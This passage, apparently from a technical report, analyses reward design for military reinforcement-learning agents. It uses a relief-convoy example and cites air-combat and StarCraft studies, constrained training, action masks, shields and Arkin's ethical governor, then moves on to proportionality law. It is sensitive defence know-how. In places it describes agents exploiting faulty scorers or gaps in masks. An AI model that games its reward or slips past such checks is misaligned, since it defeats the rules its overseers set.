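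$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding $F$ to any reward function leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved that if an extra reward cannot be written in this form, it changes the best policy for some environment and some original reward.

Let the potential be minus the distance to the clinic in kilometres. Without discounting, a kilometre forward earns 1 point and a kilometre back costs 1, so the round trip pays nothing. With discounting, the extra rewards over $T$ steps add up to

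$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the starting point, the end point and the elapsed time remain. A convoy that drives back and forth for ten minutes collects exactly what it would have collected by standing still for ten minutes. On a mission that starts 40 kilometres out and ends at the clinic, where the potential is zero, the extra rewards total 40 points whichever road the convoy takes.

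The designer also has to set the potential to zero when a mission ends in failure. Otherwise, a convoy destroyed 5 kilometres from the clinic would collect 35 extra points without discounting, while one that turned back 30 kilometres from the clinic would collect only 10. The agent would then have a reason to press on into an ambush.

Because the theorem shows that potential-based rewards cannot change the best policy, they cannot express a priority. If a commander wants the trucks to stay out of the crowded market, the main reward needs a penalty for entering it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a limited training run will find the best policy, and a misleading potential can slow the search. But reviewers can use it to check a reward function by asking whether each term is there to speed up learning or because the commander cares about it. Terms that are there to speed up learning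 should be potential-based.

### When luck distorts the reward

Chance affects whether a missile hits in air combat, so an agent that learns from results alone will sometimes abandon good tactics after a miss and repeat bad ones after a lucky hit. In *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) tested a remedy at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory. Two learning fighters modelled on the F-16 fought one scripted opponent that patrolled and attacked, dodged missiles, held its fire until close range, or switched among these tactics whenever it lost.

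The researchers compared three reward functions. The simplest gave 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A second, based on expert knowledge, gave three quarters of its weight to winning, one eighth to time and one eighth to missile use. When the team won, it rewarded finishing quickly and using fewer missiles. When the team lost, it rewarded surviving longer and firing more missiles, on the theory that a team that creates many chances will eventually succeed with one.

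The third rewarded each missile for its probability of kill, the chance that it would destroy its target, whether or not it would in fact have done so. In training, the missiles did no damage, so the fight continued after one arrived. If the first missile to reach its target had a probability of 0.1, its team received 0.1, which left 0.9 to be earned. A second missile with a probability of 0.8 then earned $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. In general, the $n$-th missile to arrive, from either side, earns

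$$r_n = p_n \prod_{m<n} (1 - p_m)$$

where $p_n$ is its probability of kill. This is the probability that the $n$-th missile would have been the one to end the fight. A team's total is therefore its chance of winning, given the shots that both sides took. On average, the third reward gives the same score as the first for the same behaviour. It removes much of the luck without changing the priorities, whereas the expert reward changes the priorities and leaves the luck in.

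Once learning had levelled off, the agents trained on kill probabilities did between 10 and 19.4 percent better than the others, depending on the opponent's tactic and the reward used for comparison. Toubman repeated the comparison in the thesis with a more realistic model of missile range. Final win rates averaged 63.5 percent with the simple reward, 62.5 percent with the expert reward and 71.5 percent with kill probabilities. The improvement over the simple reward was eight percentage points, which the thesis reports as a relative gain of 12.6 percent.

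Toubman attributes the expert reward's poor results to its two extra terms, but the learning rule in the thesis suggests a more specific cause. The agents learned by dynamic scripting, which assembles behaviour from hand-written if-then rules and adjusts each rule's weight after a fight. A reward $r$ changed the weights by $100(r - 0.5)$ but never lowered them by more than 25. Under the expert reward, a defeat scored at most 0.25, so every defeat produced the same cut of 25, however long the team had survived and however many missiles it had fired. The expert reward therefore affected learning only by giving most victories a smaller bonus, between 25 and 50 instead of always 50. A designer has to check how the training algorithm uses a reward as well as what the reward contains.

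The result is credible for this kind of problem, but its scope is narrow. Dynamic scripting can only recombine existing rules, and the simulator supplied each missile's exact probability of kill. Toubman and colleagues point out that all three functions reward effective rather than realistic behaviour, although a training opponent needs to be realistic. The principle still applies to the convoy. If an escort's reckless shot happens to miss everybody, the penalty should reflect the harm the shot was likely to cause.

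### Doctrine as guidance outside the reward

Expert knowledge can also enter training without becoming a reward term. In *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) tried this at the US Army Research Laboratory, using battles between two teams of eight marines in the video game StarCraft II. The doctrine they tested was the single envelopment, in which one force holds the enemy's attention from the front while another attacks from the side or rear.

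The learning side earned 10 points for each enemy killed and another 200 for killing all eight. It lost no points for its own casualties, so a victory scored 280 whether one marine survived or all eight did. Omitting a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Because dead marines cannot shoot, these agents still had an indirect reason to keep them alive, but the reward gave them no direct one.

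In the version without doctrine, all the marines started together. Two other versions placed half of them on the flank at the start and left the rest to learning. A fourth marched both groups to their attack positions by a fixed script before learning took over. The researchers trained ten models of each kind for a million steps:

| Version | Enemy knowledge | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No doctrine | Only the group that set off a sensor | 70% |
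| Flank start | Only the group that set off a sensor | 91% |
| Scripted manoeuvre | Only the group that set off a sensor | 93% |
| Flank start | Both groups | 100% |

Three of the ten models without doctrine learned to do nothing. They lost few marines and won at most a fifth of their battles. The reward function gave no credit for avoiding losses, so doing nothing earned them no reward, and they probably explored poorly rather than exploited the reward function. Most models that started on the flank learned to lure the enemy into an ambush, a tactic nobody had scripted.

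Basak and colleagues conclude that doctrine guides agents towards useful parts of a large space of possibilities. The evidence fits that view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a force starting on the enemy's flank has an easier task than one that must find its own way there. Ten models per version is a small sample, and the scripted manoeuvre, which contained the most doctrine, did no better than the flank start in the version where the enemy saw both groups. Still, the approach has an advantage over an extra reward for flanking. It helps agents discover the tactic without rewarding the tactic itself, so they can drop it where it doesn't work.

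### What recent air-combat rewards contain

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 give examples of what researchers reward in simulated air combat. They come from only two groups, one in Switzerland and one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so they are not a representative sample of the field. All four reward kills or victories and penalise losses. Other common reward terms cover being in a good position behind or facing the enemy, avoiding incoming missiles, conserving ammunition and staying on the map.

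In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a Swiss group (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) trains separate policies for fighting and escaping, and a commander policy that chooses between them. The fighting policy earns 1 to 2 points for a kill and loses 2 for being shot down, 2 for shooting down a friend and 5 for leaving the map. The group chose the 5-point penalty so that an aircraft that kills two opponents and then leaves the map ends with a negative score. It also intended the penalty for being shot down to outweigh the reward for a kill, but a kill that earns the full 2 points cancels that penalty. The commander policy's reward has no penalty for friendly fire.

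In a more realistic simulator with F-16s and A-4s, the same group traded kills against losses at different rates at different levels. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) give the attack policy, which flies the aircraft, up to 10 points for a kill from directly behind. They deduct 5 for being shot down or crashing and 0.1 for each shot. The commander policy, which decides when to attack, receives at most 5 for the same kill and also loses 5 for an aircraft. The attack policy will therefore accept a risk of loss up to twice as high as the commander policy will. Designers of systems with several layers have to compare these rates across layers.

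The Chinese papers show that a term's stated weight can be a poor guide to its importance. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Liu and Gao (2026) use weights of 0.3 for the result, 0.4 for positional advantage and 0.3 for missile threats, which they say they chose empirically. Position has the largest weight, but a win scores 1,000 before weighting and positional advantage at most 1 per step, so a win is worth 300 points and a step in perfect position 0.4. Without discounting, the agent would need 750 such steps to match one win.

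The positional term also isn't potential-based, because it rewards the agent for being in a good position rather than for reaching one. An agent that could win now but waits one more step gains up to 0.4 points and loses $300(1-\gamma)$ through discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it loses 3 points by waiting, so it does better to win immediately. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it loses only 0.3, so an agent in a near-perfect position would do better to follow its enemy than to shoot. This result is calculated from the reward values, and Li and colleagues did not observe the behaviour.

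*DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for position and adds separate reward terms for kills and deaths and a penalty for leaving the operational zone. It deliberately gives no reward for teamwork, such as concentrating fire on one enemy, and relies on the policy's structure to produce it. The agents won 87 percent of their fights, so cooperation does not always need its own reward term.

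None of the four reward functions has a term for rules of engagement, such as identifying a target, warning it, waiting for permission to fire or keeping clear of civilian aircraft. The penalty for shooting a friend comes closest, and the boundary penalty could be adapted for a no-fly zone if the designer drew the boundary around the right area. Adding a term for civilian aircraft would not be enough, because the agents' observations include only friends, enemies and, in the Chinese papers, missiles. These omissions are reasonable in research on winning simulated dogfights, but not in a reward function for an agent that has to follow rules of engagement.

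### Weighted sums, strict rankings and menus of trade-offs

A weighted sum is simple and works with any standard training method, but it lets a large enough gain on one goal offset a loss on any other. A strict, or lexicographic, ordering ranks the goals instead. The agent first finds the policies that do best on the top goal, then picks the best of those on the next goal. A multi-objective approach scores each goal separately, finds the policies that no other policy beats on every goal, and lets the commander choose among them.

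The methods can give different answers from the same facts. Suppose that training or analysis has produced four plans for the convoy:

| Plan | Chance of delivery by dusk | Trucks lost on average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct road | 95% | 3 |
| Bypass | 94% | 0.5 |
| Wait for engineers to clear a road | 75% | 0.25 |
| Turn back at the first sign of trouble | 70% | 0 |

With 100 points for a delivery and minus 10 for each truck lost, the bypass scores highest with 89 points and the direct road lowest with 65. Under a strict ordering with delivery first, the convoy takes the direct road, losing two and a half more trucks on average to raise the chance of delivery by one percentage point. With losses first, it turns back at the first sign of trouble. Exact ties are rare when goals are measured in probabilities, so under a strict ordering the lower goals rarely affect the choice. Designers therefore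 often add a tolerance. If any plan within two percentage points of the best chance of delivery is good enough, the convoy takes the bypass again.

A weighted sum can score every victory above every defeat and still not give winning strict priority, because training maximizes the average score. In Toubman's expert reward, every victory scored at least 0.75 and every defeat at most 0.25. A policy that wins half its fights quickly with one missile, and loses the rest slowly after firing everything, averages about 0.6. One that wins 60 percent of its fights, but always late and with every missile gone, and loses the rest at once without firing, averages 0.45. Training would therefore favor the first policy, even though it wins less often.

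Showing the commander the whole table avoids some of this guesswork. The bypass wins at any penalty between 0.4 and 48 points per truck, so the commander only has to confirm that a truck is worth more than a 250th of a delivery and less than about half of one. The table also includes waiting for the engineers, which would not win under any weighting because it beats turning back only if the penalty is below 20 points per truck and beats the bypass only if it is above 76. Yet a commander who has been told to keep expected losses below 0.3 trucks could sensibly choose to wait. Few commanders would plan a mission by tossing a coin between the bypass and turning back, although that would give a better average, 82 percent at the same expected loss.

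Each option on a menu may need its own training run, and with five or six goals the menu becomes too long to read before a mission. The commander also chooses before the convoy leaves, but priorities can change on the road. *Hierarchical, Discontinuous Agent Reinforcement Learning Rewards in Complex Military-Oriented Environments* (Newton, Ballinger and colleagues, 2022) addresses this last problem for simulated opponents, which have to pursue competing and even contradictory objectives. It investigates agents that keep the rewards for different goals separate and can re-prioritise the goals according to a hierarchy. For the convoy, this could mean that speed comes first until a truck breaks down, and then protecting the crew does. The reward for the same action would then change abruptly, and the agent would have to observe the breakdown to make sense of the change.

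For the goals in the convoy's order, a weighted sum checked against a table of trade-offs is probably the most practical choice, since the commander would accept losing some trucks for a better chance of delivery. The ban on armed vehicles in the hospital zone is different, because if it were a weighted term, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

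## Encoding prohibitions as penalties, constraints or blocked actions

A designer can build the ban on armed vehicles in the hospital zone into training as a penalty, a constraint or an action mask. A penalty reduces the reward when the convoy enters the zone. With a constraint, training maximises the reward while keeping the expected number of entries under a stated limit. An action mask removes moves into the zone from the agent's options, so the agent cannot choose them however much reward they would bring.

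Suppose the road through the zone gets the supplies to the clinic by dusk in 90 percent of missions, and the lawful road in only 60 percent. A delivery earns 100 points, and for simplicity lost trucks carry no penalty. Without a ban, the road through the zone earns an average of 90 points and the lawful road 60, so the agent learns to send the convoy past the hospital.

### A penalty can be too large as well as too small

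If the scorer, the part of the program that detects breaches, never made a mistake, any penalty above 30 points would keep the convoy out. But suppose it checks positions only every few minutes and catches just 10 percent of real breaches. Its map is also coarse, so it wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful runs. With a penalty of $P$ points per flag, the lawful road is worth $60 - 0.01P$ on average and the road through the zone $90 - 0.1P$:

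| Penalty | Lawful road | Through the zone | Stay at base | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90 | 0 | Through the zone |
| 200 | 58 | 70 | 0 | Through the zone |
| 1,000 | 50 | −10 | 0 | Lawful road |
| 10,000 | −40 | −910 | 0 | Stay at base |

With a penalty of 200, twice the value of a delivery, the breach still scores 70 points and the lawful road 58. At 10,000, false alarms deduct an average of 100 points per mission from the lawful road's score, which is more than its deliveries earn, so the convoy scores highest by never leaving. Lawful delivery is the best policy only when the penalty is between about 333 and 6,000.

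More generally, if the scorer flags a share $d$ of real breaches and a share $f$ of lawful runs, the penalty has to satisfy

$$\frac{30}{d - f} < P < \frac{60}{f}$$

No penalty satisfies both conditions once $f$ reaches two thirds of $d$, which here means a false-alarm rate of 6.7 percent. A designer who multiplies the penalty by ten after every observed breach moves towards the upper limit, and won't know where it lies without measuring the false alarms.

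Penalties near the top of the range also slow learning. With a penalty of 5,000 points, the lawful road averages 10 points, but one lawful run in a hundred loses 5,000 to a false alarm. Estimating that average to within a standard error of 5 points takes about 10,000 practice missions, compared with about 500 at a penalty of 1,000. An agent that encounters a false alarm early may abandon the lawful road.

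A small penalty can work fairly well when the program detects breaches reliably. In *AI Fire Support Officer*, Lee, Eom and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated South Korean system to choose the type and quantity of ammunition for each target. The reward is highest when the damage matches what the commander asked for, and it falls twice as fast for too little damage as for too much. The agent loses 1 point for breaking a rule. In tests, it never used ammunition banned against a given target. It gave priority to the preferred type in 98.4 percent of cases and kept to the types each friendly unit may use in 97.9 percent.

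The last figure means that about one choice in 48 broke a rule the program could look up beforehand, though Lee and colleagues regard these results as strong. If the designers had removed the other types from each unit's list, compliance would have been 100 percent.

### A limit instead of a price

Constrained training lets the designer state how many breaches are acceptable rather than what each one costs. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected number of breaches per mission and $d$ the limit. Training then looks for

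$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The most common technique, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, is the Lagrangian method. It replaces the limit with a penalty $\lambda$, called the multiplier, which changes during training:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

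After each round of training, the program compares the breach rate with the limit and updates the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the agent breaches too often and falls when it has room to spare.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should start from a constraint whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. In one of their examples, finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. Their point about accountability probably matters more for rules of engagement. Anyone can check a stated limit and object to it, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. A legal adviser who reads "at most 0.05 breaches per mission" sees that the designer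 has allowed some breaches, but could easily approve "penalty: 200", which in the convoy's case leads to a breach on every mission.

Assume for now that the program counts every breach correctly. The best policy under a limit of 0.05 uses the whole allowance. The convoy takes the lawful road in nineteen missions out of twenty and drives through the hospital zone in the other, for an average of $0.95 \times 60 + 0.05 \times 90 = 61.5$ points. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hard constraints and cost budgets separately, and a limit of 0.05 is a budget. A budget would suit fuel or lost trucks, but the order bans armed vehicles from the zone on every mission.

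Even a very low limit applies only to an average, because the usual methods aim to bound a policy's expected cost, as *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) notes in discussing rules for investment portfolios. But good conduct at other times cannot make up for some harms. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) rejects letting a spacecraft exceed the force limit when it catches a tumbling object and compensate afterwards, because a single hard blow can fracture the object. Similarly, nineteen lawful missions do not help patients caught in a firefight during the twentieth.

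The multiplier method may not settle on one breach in twenty either. Suppose $\eta = 10$ and the agent retrains fully after each adjustment. The multiplier starts at zero, so the agent enters the zone on every mission and $\lambda$ rises by $10 \times (1 - 0.05) = 9.5$ a round. After four rounds it reaches 38, more than the 30 points the forbidden road gains, so the agent switches to the lawful road. The multiplier then falls by 0.5 a round until it drops below 30 and the agent returns to the zone for one round. Over a long run, the agent breaches in 5 percent of rounds, as the limit requires. But in any single round the policy breaches either on every mission or on none, so a designer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a policy that breaches on every mission.

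Real training changes the policy more gradually, but similar failures occur. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a multiplier with a hard override in simulated control tasks where the agent decides how long to wait before its next adjustment. The override replaces the agent's action whenever a safety check predicts trouble, so it records no violations by construction, regardless of how well the check predicts trouble. With the multiplier, violation rates were 7.95 percent for a pendulum and 35.4 percent for a small four-rotor drone, but they had risen to about 43 and 59 percent in the versions left at the end of training. The final pendulum rate varied by almost 49 points either way between training runs, which suggests some runs ended with near-constant violations and others with almost none.

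Better control of the multiplier can help. Ramirez and colleagues built a small problem in which every fixed penalty leads to one of two extremes, either ignoring the limit or overshooting it with heavy losses. Adjusting the multiplier produced the right answer, provided the adjustments were damped enough.

Damping cannot correct a faulty scorer. If the limit of 0.05 applies to flags rather than real breaches, each lawful mission produces 0.01 flags on average and each trip through the zone produces 0.10. The agent can then enter the zone in 44 percent of missions and still meet the limit. With a limit of zero, false alarms put even the lawful road over the limit, and the only acceptable policy is to stay at base. A limit of exactly 0.01 would give lawful delivery every time, but the designer would have to know the false-alarm rate to choose it.

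No open literature from 2025 or 2026 seems to report constrained training under actual rules of engagement. The nearest work is probably *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), which trained a game-playing agent to carry out commands. Its constraints set a minimum success rate of about 80 percent for each of sixteen commands. At the end of training, the success rates ranged from 75 to 100 percent.

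The researchers then froze the agent and changed its commands to see whether its behaviour changed. When the command called for heavy or ranged units, every new military unit was of that type. Commands about posture were less successful. In a set of mid-game positions, the agent met the criterion in all eight trials, but it advanced equally far whichever posture command it received, so it had satisfied the constraint by doing what it would have done anyway. A convoy could pass a test of the hospital ban in the same way if the lawful road was the fastest in every training scenario.

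### Taking the action away

An action mask is a function $m(s, a)$ that equals 1 if the agent may take action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it may not. The program sets the probability of every blocked action to zero and scales up the rest:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b m(s, b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

Suppose that at a junction the agent would take the hospital road with 70 percent probability, take the lawful road with 20 percent and halt with 10 percent. Masking the hospital road raises the probability of taking the lawful road to 67 percent and of halting to 33 percent. The extra 30 points for the hospital road no longer matter, because the agent cannot collect them.

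Programmers mostly use masks to exclude moves that a game or simulator would reject. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) found no earlier work that used them for any other purpose, and argues that masks can impose human rules equally well.

In theory, a penalty that grows without limit becomes equivalent to a mask. *VAM* (2026), a study using chess, derives this for a program that ends the game and imposes a penalty whenever the agent picks a move outside the permitted list. The equivalence holds because the program can determine with certainty whether a move was on the list. The convoy's scorer evaluates whole missions and wrongly marks 1 percent of the lawful ones as violations, so an infinite penalty would lead the agent to keep the trucks at base. A mask checks each move before the agent makes it, and a mistaken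 block usually causes only a delay or a detour.

### The German study of operational plans

The most detailed military account of replacing rewards with masks comes from Airbus Defence and Space and the German armed forces. In *Advancing Military Decision Support*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025) wanted to test operational plans by having learning agents carry them out in a simulator called ReLeGSim. The agent commands companies in a battalion-level battle where an attacker tries to capture a target area and a defender tries to hold it. At each decision, the agent selects a company, then a basic action, such as moving, taking up a defensive position, observing or requesting fire support, and finally the details, such as where to move.

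The first reward function gave the agent a small reward for each step towards the target and a small penalty for each step away. It also gave a large reward for capturing the area in time, adjusted for the number of friendly units that survived. Nothing in this function referred to a plan, so when the team needed the agent to follow one, they added a reward for staying within a certain distance of the assigned path and a penalty for straying far from it.

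The goals conflicted. An agent that avoids losses has a reason to hold back, but capturing the target may require it to pursue the enemy aggressively. Staying on the path could also mean giving up a tactical advantage. The reward function grew to more than 200 lines of complex code that the team found hard to maintain, understand or predict, and rewards failed to make the agent follow the plan. A hierarchy of agents modelled on the chain of command had also caused trouble, because the lower-level units struggled to follow orders while responding to their own tactical situation.

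Hard masks replaced the plan-following rewards. If a plan assigns a company to a path, the program blocks any move that would take the company off that path and restricts it to nearby destinations. The reward function could then return to scoring the mission itself. The agent learned to fight without a plan before it had to follow one. Training ran through levels of increasing difficulty, from one attacker facing no defenders to seven units on each side, and took 12 days on one graphics card and 60 processors.

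Masks also influenced how the agent gives orders. An earlier version wrote orders in natural language, but there were so many possible orders that learning suffered, and many were invalid. The team also found it hard to apply changing masks to free text, so it switched to a structured list of actions.

Möbius and colleagues report that masks made the agent more predictable, and they state in the abstract that masking outperformed reward shaping in experiments, but they give no side-by-side figures. They chart mission success and losses across the training levels and compare plans using heatmaps and performance indicators. They do not show how often agents left the plan or won under each method. They also report no attempt at constrained training. The study is credible as an engineering team's account of what it abandoned and why, but it doesn't establish how much better masks are or whether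 a simpler penalty would have worked.

Masks also suited the project's purpose. The team wanted to find out whether a plan works, so it needed the agent to follow the plan even where it was bad. This reason applies less to a relief convoy, which follows its route in order to reach the clinic.

### Shields and the ethical governor

A mask that checks only the next move can let the convoy reach a position where every possible move is prohibited. Suppose a steep, icy lane runs downhill into the hospital zone, and loaded trucks cannot stop or turn once they start down it. The mask allows the turn into the lane because the top lies outside the zone, but a moment later it has to block the only movement that is physically possible.

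A shield is a filter on the agent's actions that enforces a formal rule, and it can look further ahead. One standard construction works backwards from the zone. Let $W_0$ be the set of all states outside it. The program then repeatedly removes any state from which no action is certain to stay within the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_k \,\}$$

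When no more states drop out, the shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie in the remaining set. The icy lane drops out, so the shield blocks the turn at the top. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield "non-blocking" if an agent that follows it always has an allowed action. The paper defines this for environments in which the probabilities of the next state are themselves uncertain.

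This guarantee holds only if the model includes everything that could happen. If the model leaves out ice, the lane looks safe. If it includes the possibility that an explosion throws a truck into the zone from any neighbouring street, the shield closes all those streets too, and the convoy may have no route left.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) distinguishes pre-shields, which restrict the options before the agent chooses, from post-shields, which check the choice and can replace it. A mask is a simple pre-shield. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan built an early military counterpart of the post-shield, the "ethical governor" (*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, 2009).

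The governor sits between the software that controls an armed robot and the robot's weapons. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first checks it against prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and suppresses it if any applies. It then looks for an obligation, meaning a rule that requires force in that situation, and suppresses the attack if it finds none. If the attack passes both checks, another routine searches for a weapon and release point that keep civilian harm within an acceptable level, which is taken from a table of hypothetical values.

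Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in an area where the drone had permission to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

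This design would be a poor fit for the convoy's order, which permits the escort to fire at attackers but does not oblige it to. A governor that requires an obligation before allowing fire would block every shot, even in self-defence, unless the escort came from a country that makes defending the unit a duty.

The two scenarios show that the logic works as intended on cases its designers chose. They do not test whether a robot could recognise a funeral, and Arkin and colleagues list accurate target identification as a major assumption. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers who submit such projects get little or no feedback, and that only the Defense Department could say whether it would use the governor.

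Newer designs also separate planning from safety filtering. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), a language model gives each vehicle a "rule of engagement", meaning a role such as defending a perimeter or scouting, while a mathematical filter enforces safety limits on the vehicles' movements. The system uses no reinforcement learning. A designer who searches for work on rules of engagement has to check which meaning of the term applies in each paper.

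### Where blocking falls short

A mask depends on what the system perceives. For the hospital zone, it needs the position of each truck. If position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 metres, a truck that appears to be 30 metres outside the boundary has a 7 percent chance of being inside. At 60 metres, the chance is about 0.1 percent. The designer can block everything within 60 metres and accept losing some lawful streets. For autonomous aircraft, *The Constitutional Controller* (2025) instead averages the probability of complying with the rules over a learned estimate of the aircraft's uncertainty, and uses the result in the cost of the aircraft's actions.

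Hostile intent has no boundary from which to measure a safety margin, so a mask on the escort's fire will allow every shot that its detector wrongly approves. Training makes this worse, because an agent that gains from a forbidden action without penalty will tend to find situations where the mask fails. The designer therefore has a reason to keep a moderate penalty in addition to the mask, preferably triggered by a separate detector.

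Rules with exceptions need more than a list of forbidden actions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving taxi that is forbidden to stop on the road. Being a taxi is a reason for an exception, but an almost empty car park nearby defeats that reason, so the ban stands. The escort's mask needs similar reasoning because it must block fire by default, allow it during an attack, and block it again once the attacker surrenders.

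Duties are harder to enforce. A mask can enforce "warn first" by blocking fire until the escort has given a warning, except when there is no time. But it can't by itself make the escort help a wounded driver. To compel one action, a mask has to block all the others, and helping someone takes a series of actions that depends on the injury, the traffic and whether anyone is still shooting. Such duties need a reward term or a constraint on the policy as a whole. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps the mission in the reward and states the norms in a logic of obligation and permission. Its algorithm searches for the best policy that satisfies the norms, but may find only a local optimum.

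Several masks together can also leave the agent with no lawful action. If a navigation error puts an armed truck deep inside the hospital zone, a mask that blocks every move ending in the zone also keeps the truck from leaving. A fallback such as halting and calling headquarters would prolong the breach, so the mask needs a separate rule for leaving, for instance one that permits any move towards the nearest edge.

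A mask can also defeat the commander's intent. Möbius and colleagues acknowledge that masks may prevent an agent from discovering good strategies that involve temporarily leaving a path to avoid a threat or seize an opportunity. If the mask allowed a convoy to use only the ordered road, the convoy would wait at a broken bridge until dusk. The choice of road should therefore be encoded in the reward, and the hospital zone, which the intent cannot override, in the mask. Masking a clause means deciding that no unforeseen event could justify an exception, and the commander or the legal adviser should make that decision.

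### Changing the rules without retraining

Political leaders can change rules of engagement far more easily than they can change the law. According to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement" to an assembly of US generals and admirals and called the rules "politically correct and overbearing". Rules can also tighten after an incident, sometimes during a mission.

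If the ban is part of the reward, changing it means changing the reward and retraining the agent, and a training run like the German one takes 12 days. *Follow the STARs* (2025) makes the same objection to methods that build formal rules into training, and presents shields, which act while the system is running, as the remedy. The ethical governor's design includes a switch that marks each rule active or inactive. It stores the rules of engagement separately for each mission and keeps the law of war in a long-term store that nobody can alter without two-key permission.

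Tightening a mask is fairly simple. If headquarters radios that the clinic's patients are now in a school and that armed vehicles must keep out of the surrounding streets, the new mask blocks those streets from the agent's next decision onwards. The agent may choose a poor route, because it learned to plan with those streets open, but it will not enter them if its map is right. Any trucks already there will need the rule for leaving.

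Loosening a mask is riskier. If headquarters opens the hospital road to armed vehicles, the agent will have no experience driving there, and its policy for that road will be little better than a guess. In the basic training method used in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), an agent learns nothing from a step on which the mask leaves only one action. In a pilot with just two training runs, masking cut one agent's score from 500 to 121 and raised the other's from 131 to 163. Those masks came from rules inferred from the agent's own behaviour, so the restrictions reinforced themselves. A mask based on rules of engagement would avoid that loop, but the agent would still learn nothing about the closed road.

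One remedy is to vary the mask during training and let the agent observe it, as *VAM* does by including the mask in the state. An agent that has trained with the hospital road both open and closed can learn a route for each case. It still needs training on the kinds of change headquarters might order. If it has never trained with the road open, the designer should keep that road blocked for the agent and leave the choice of route to the convoy's commander.

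## Proportionality and other legal standards that call for judgment

A mask works for the hospital zone because a program can check a truck's position against a line on a map. Other parts of the law require judgment. Suppose a sniper on the roof of a block of flats opens fire on the convoy. The rules of engagement allow the escort to fire back, but the law also forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively. The designer has to decide how the agent should handle the word "excessive".

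### What proportionality compares

The proportionality test in Article 51(5)(b) of the First Additional Protocol is whether the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, International Committee of the Red Cross edition, 1977).

Proportionality is a standard that calls for judgment. It has no numerical threshold like a speed limit, where anyone with an accurate instrument will agree on whether a driver broke it. Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, draws on court rulings, military manuals and a 2016 meeting of about 20 experts to explain why the standard is hard to apply. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia described the comparison as one between "unlike quantities and values", since no common unit covers a dead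 sniper and a dead child. The words "expected" and "anticipated" also mean that the assessment is made before the attack. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, and they try to exclude hindsight. The reward should likewise penalize the agent for the harm it had reason to expect, as with the escort's reckless shot.

The Israeli High Court of Justice considered a case much like the convoy's. It thought that soldiers could shoot at a sniper on a porch even if a civilian might be hit, but could not bomb the building from the air if that would harm scores of residents and passers-by. The court did not say where the line falls between these extremes, and the examples in military manuals are usually just as clear-cut. Gisel reports that killing a sniper brings less military advantage if the soldiers under fire are in an armoured vehicle.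 A reward table with fixed points for each sniper killed and each civilian harmed would give the same score whether or not the soldiers had that protection.

### Precautions compare harm with harm

The duty of precautions in Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible to verify" the target and to take "all feasible precautions" against civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

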